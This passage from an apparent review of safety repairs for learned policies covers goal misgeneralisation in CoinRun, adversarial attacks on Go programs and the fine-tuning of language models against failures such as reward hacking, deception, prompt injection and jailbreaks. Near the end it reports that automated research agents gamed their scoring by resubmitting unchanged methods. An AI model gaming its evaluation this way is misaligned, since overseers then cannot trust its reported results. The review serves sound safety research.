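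| What to look for | What the paper should report |
|---|---|
| Requirement | The risk bound or cost budget, and the starting states it covers |
| Safety | Risk before and after, with the model used or the number of new, independent runs and a confidence limit |
| Usefulness | Goal probability and return before and after, in original units, beside a safe reference policy |
| Size of the change | The distance measure, its direction and how it weights states |
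| Unlisted faults | Results on cases that played no part in the repair |
| Regressions | Their number, and the number of cases that the original policy passed |
| Search results | The tester and its budget, kept separate from the estimate of risk |
| Variation | The number of repaired policies, the share that meet the requirement and the worst result |
| Trade-offs | Return and risk at several settings, for each environment separately |
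| Cost | Finding the failures, repairing and verifying, with environment steps and human labels listed separately |

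## Do repairs hold outside the cases they were made for?

Engineers repair a policy using a limited set of failures, but the policy will later face other situations. Three tests show how well it copes with them:

- **New cases:** run the policy from starting states that played no part in the repair, in the same environment.
- **Changed environment:** alter something that stayed the same throughout training and repair, such as the location of the goal.
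- **Searching opponent:** let somebody experiment with the repaired policy and look for the failures that remain.

Cascioli and colleagues' leaf edits did well on new cases because they also removed many unlisted faults. But a good result on new cases is weak evidence of how a policy will fare against an opponent who can choose the starting state. A test on new cases estimates the average risk, Σₛ p(s) · risk(s), where p(s) is the probability of starting in state s. The opponent cares only about the largest value of risk(s).

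A policy's average risk can be far lower than its risk against an opponent who chooses the start. König and colleagues found a CartPole policy that failed from 12 of 100 million sampled starts. Its average risk is about 0.00000012, but an opponent who knows one of those 12 starts can make it fail every time. Even an opponent who tries starts at random has a 70 per cent chance of finding a failure within 10 million attempts.

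Whether rare failures matter depends on how people will use the policy. A warehouse robot that nobody wants to sabotage mainly needs a low average risk. Rare failures also matter if somebody gains from the policy's failures, or if the policy must have zero risk from every starting state.

### When the coin moves

CoinRun is a video game in which the agent starts at the left end of a level and must reach a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on randomly generated levels that always had the coin at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin to random places, the agents still dodged the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses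 them to pursue the wrong goal.

Testing more levels with the coin at the end could not have exposed the mistake, because running to the end and fetching the coin earn the same reward there. A safety repair can go wrong in the same way. Suppose the speeding car always practises on tracks with a sign 15 cells before the wall and learns to brake at the sign. It will pass every test on such tracks but crash on a track without the sign.

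Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the levels. When just 2 per cent of the levels had a randomly placed coin, the agents ran past it much less often, and larger shares reduced the failure further. However, these agents saw the mixed levels from the start of training, so the experiment shows how to prevent the mistake. An agent that has already learned the wrong goal may need a larger share of these levels.

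The variety required also depends on the task. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that, in a replication of CoinRun, spreading the coins over the rightmost 20 per cent of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. In a maze where a mouse searches for cheese, Langosco and colleagues varied the cheese's position within a region in one corner. The mouse kept relying on the location until that region was quite large.

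They also found a problem for repairs that rely on a learned critic. The critic used to train the CoinRun policy gave its highest values to states just before the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. When the researchers made the wall passable, the agent ran through it in all 114 tests, leaving the states with the highest values. The policy and its critic had learned different wrong goals, so correcting one would not necessarily correct the other.

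### Correcting a learned goal

Adding levels with a moved coin works only if somebody suspects that the coin's position matters. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies training methods that automatically search for levels that reveal such flaws.

They first show why ordinary training can miss the problem. The return in every level is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and α is the share of training levels in which the right and wrong goals require different behaviour. An agent with the wrong goal loses at most 1 in those levels and nothing in the others, so its average loss is at most α. If α is no larger than ε, training that stops within ε of the best possible average return can produce an agent with the wrong goal.

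The proposed remedy is to train on the levels with the highest regret, which is the best possible return in a level minus the return the agent earns. A mouse that always runs to the corner has no regret when the cheese is there and high regret when it is elsewhere. A program that selects high-regret levels will keep choosing levels with the cheese elsewhere until the mouse learns to run to the cheese. If the agent's regret is at most ε in its worst level, its average regret is at most ε for any mixture of levels.

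Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this on three grid games. For agents to learn the right goal from randomly chosen levels, about 10 per cent of the levels had to be revealing in two games and 1 per cent in the third. The strongest regret-based method still worked well in all three games when only one level in 100,000 was revealing. But it used the best possible return for every level, which engineers usually don't know.

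When the same method had to estimate the best return from the agent's past attempts, it did worse than training on random levels in a game about collecting keys to open chests. The agent rarely earned a high return in the revealing levels, so the method probably underestimated the best return there. The method also requires a simulator that can produce revealing levels and a reward that is correct in them.

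All these agents learned from scratch. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) instead trained agents to reach one object in a maze, such as a red cross, and then retrained copies to reach another. Afterwards they put two objects in each maze and recorded which one the agent reached first. They tested 276 pairs of objects, some with colours or shapes that no agent had seen in training.

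In Brown and Young's maze experiments, retrained agents still valued features of their first goal, even if the second goal lacked them. If the two goals shared a feature, such as colour, retraining strengthened the agents' preference for it, and they learned much less about the new feature. Repair by further training could therefore leave an old preference intact, and it could reappear in situations the new training didn't cover. The mazes contained no hazards, so whether unsafe habits persist in the same way remains untested. Brown and Young also built a simple model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history, which could help engineers decide what to test after a repair.

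Other methods act after the environment has changed. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, let a CoinRun agent ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. This consistently improved performance, but when the requests depended on the agent's internal state, they came only after it had made a mistake, which would be too late for the speeding car. Another paper, *CoinRun* (2023), reports that an agent learned the intended goal by continuing to train on the changed levels without reward information, but this requires a safe place to practise. A shield can't replace that practice if the change has made its model of the environment wrong.

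### When the opponent adapts

Go is a board game in which two players place stones and capture each other's groups by surrounding them. The best Go programs are much stronger than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attacking program that beats KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, by exploiting how KataGo misjudges certain ring-shaped groups. The attacker won 97 per cent of its games against a 2022 version of KataGo, but it loses to human amateurs.

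In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences for KataGo. The first, which KataGo's developers had already tried, was to start a small share of its training games from positions based on the attack. The second was to train the defender and the attacker alternately for nine rounds. The third was to replace KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its representation of the board from local patterns, with a transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

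They then trained new attackers against each defended program. These attackers could query the program's network about any position but could not see its weights.

| Defence | Games won by known attackers | Games won by newly trained attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Practice positions | 0% | 92%, and 91% with a different kind of attack |
| Nine rounds of training | A low single-digit percentage | 90% and 81% |
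| Transformer network | 2.5% | 78% |

The percentages come from games with different amounts of search, so they cannot be used to rank the defences. Searching more positions before each move often helped the defender. After the nine rounds, one new attacker won 81 per cent of games when the defender used 512 search steps per move, but 4 per cent when it used 4,096. Another new attacker still won 42 per cent when the defender used 65,536.

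Most of the new attacks were variations on the old one. Human players find the differences subtle and can defend against all the variants about equally well, but the programs failed to transfer what they had learned between them. A repair may therefore not carry over to what an engineer would consider another case of the same fault.

The nine rounds resemble the repair loop of Cascioli and colleagues. But the proof that their loop ends with a safe policy relies on a complete verifier, and Go has far too many positions to verify completely.

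Whether attacking takes more computing power than defending depends on which training one counts. Training the new attackers in the first two rows took from under 5 to 26 per cent of the computing power used to train the programs they beat, but most of those programs' training went into learning to play Go. Within the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as defending against them. Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against a fixed attack takes little computing power, and that a large enough collection of attacks might one day make a Go program fully robust.

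In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) combined convolutional and transformer layers in one network. They tested it only against the known attacker and left other attack strategies to future work. They played 720 games, starting from 24 positions that already contained the dangerous pattern. The attack succeeded in 70 per cent of games against an ordinary convolutional network and 24 per cent against the combined one. This improvement may not hold against a newly trained attacker. The pure transformer had lost only 2.5 per cent of its games to the original attacker, but a newly trained one won 78 per cent.

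Go is a demanding test because the opponent influences the game at every turn and can look for the program's weaknesses, whereas a robot does not normally face such an opponent. In other respects a Go program should be easy to defend, since the rules are fixed, the possible moves are few and the programs are already far better than their human opponents.

### Repairing language models

A language model can also be treated as a policy whose state is the text so far and whose action is the next piece of text. However, nobody can list all the states or say exactly which are unsafe. For example, whether a model should reveal an address may depend on who is asking and why. The risk also depends on what users will write, so nobody can compute it exactly.

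Researchers can still measure failures on samples. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) used an automated agent to reduce several safety failures by fine-tuning. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise and test training methods for ten failures in small language models. For each failure, the agents tried to improve scores on three to five benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. The table shows the share of the gap between the original score and a perfect score that the best method closed. For example, raising a score from 0.6 to 0.9 closes 75 per cent of the gap.

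| Failure | Gap closed |
|---|---|
| Reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of the goal) | 96% |
| Deception | 82% |
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data) | 79% |
| Jailbreaks (complying with disguised harmful requests) | 67% |
| Social bias | 60% |
| Privacy violation | 57% |
| Power seeking | 41% |
| Hallucination (claims that the given source does not support) | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% |
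| Sycophancy (giving in to a user's false belief) | 26% |

Chen and colleagues also tested general knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following to detect lost capability. They rejected a method if the repaired model's 95 per cent confidence interval on any of these tests lay entirely below the original model's. This rule catches large losses, but a drop of 5 points would pass if each interval extends 3 points either way.

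The best-scoring method for each failure also beat the original model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. Methods chosen for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and improved almost all the results in simulated conversations designed to provoke the failures. When the agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. The simulated conversations come closest to testing the model against an opponent that searches for weaknesses, but a defence can look much worse once somebody trains an attacker specifically against it, as happened in Go.

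Chen and colleagues acknowledge that benchmarks and simulated conversations are only proxies for behaviour in real use. They did not test whether the repairs survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, and the methods may have damaged abilities the researchers did not measure. They also caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance.

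Measuring fixes together with regressions carries over well from grids to language models. In a separate experiment on an early version of a much larger model, Claude Opus 4.8, the researchers repaired all ten failures together. They rejected any method that made one of the failures significantly worse or made the model refuse more harmless requests, since a model can avoid harm by refusing too much, just as a robot can stay safe by never moving.

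Upper limits on risk estimated from samples also carry over if the test prompts resemble real use and the judge is reliable. If the judge misses one failure in five, for example, 300 prompts without a recorded failure put the upper limit at about 1.25 per cent instead of 1 per cent.

Guarantees that need a complete model do not hold when no such model is available. Without a list of states and their transition probabilities, an engineer cannot compute the safe region or the exact risk, or prove that no unsafe run remains.
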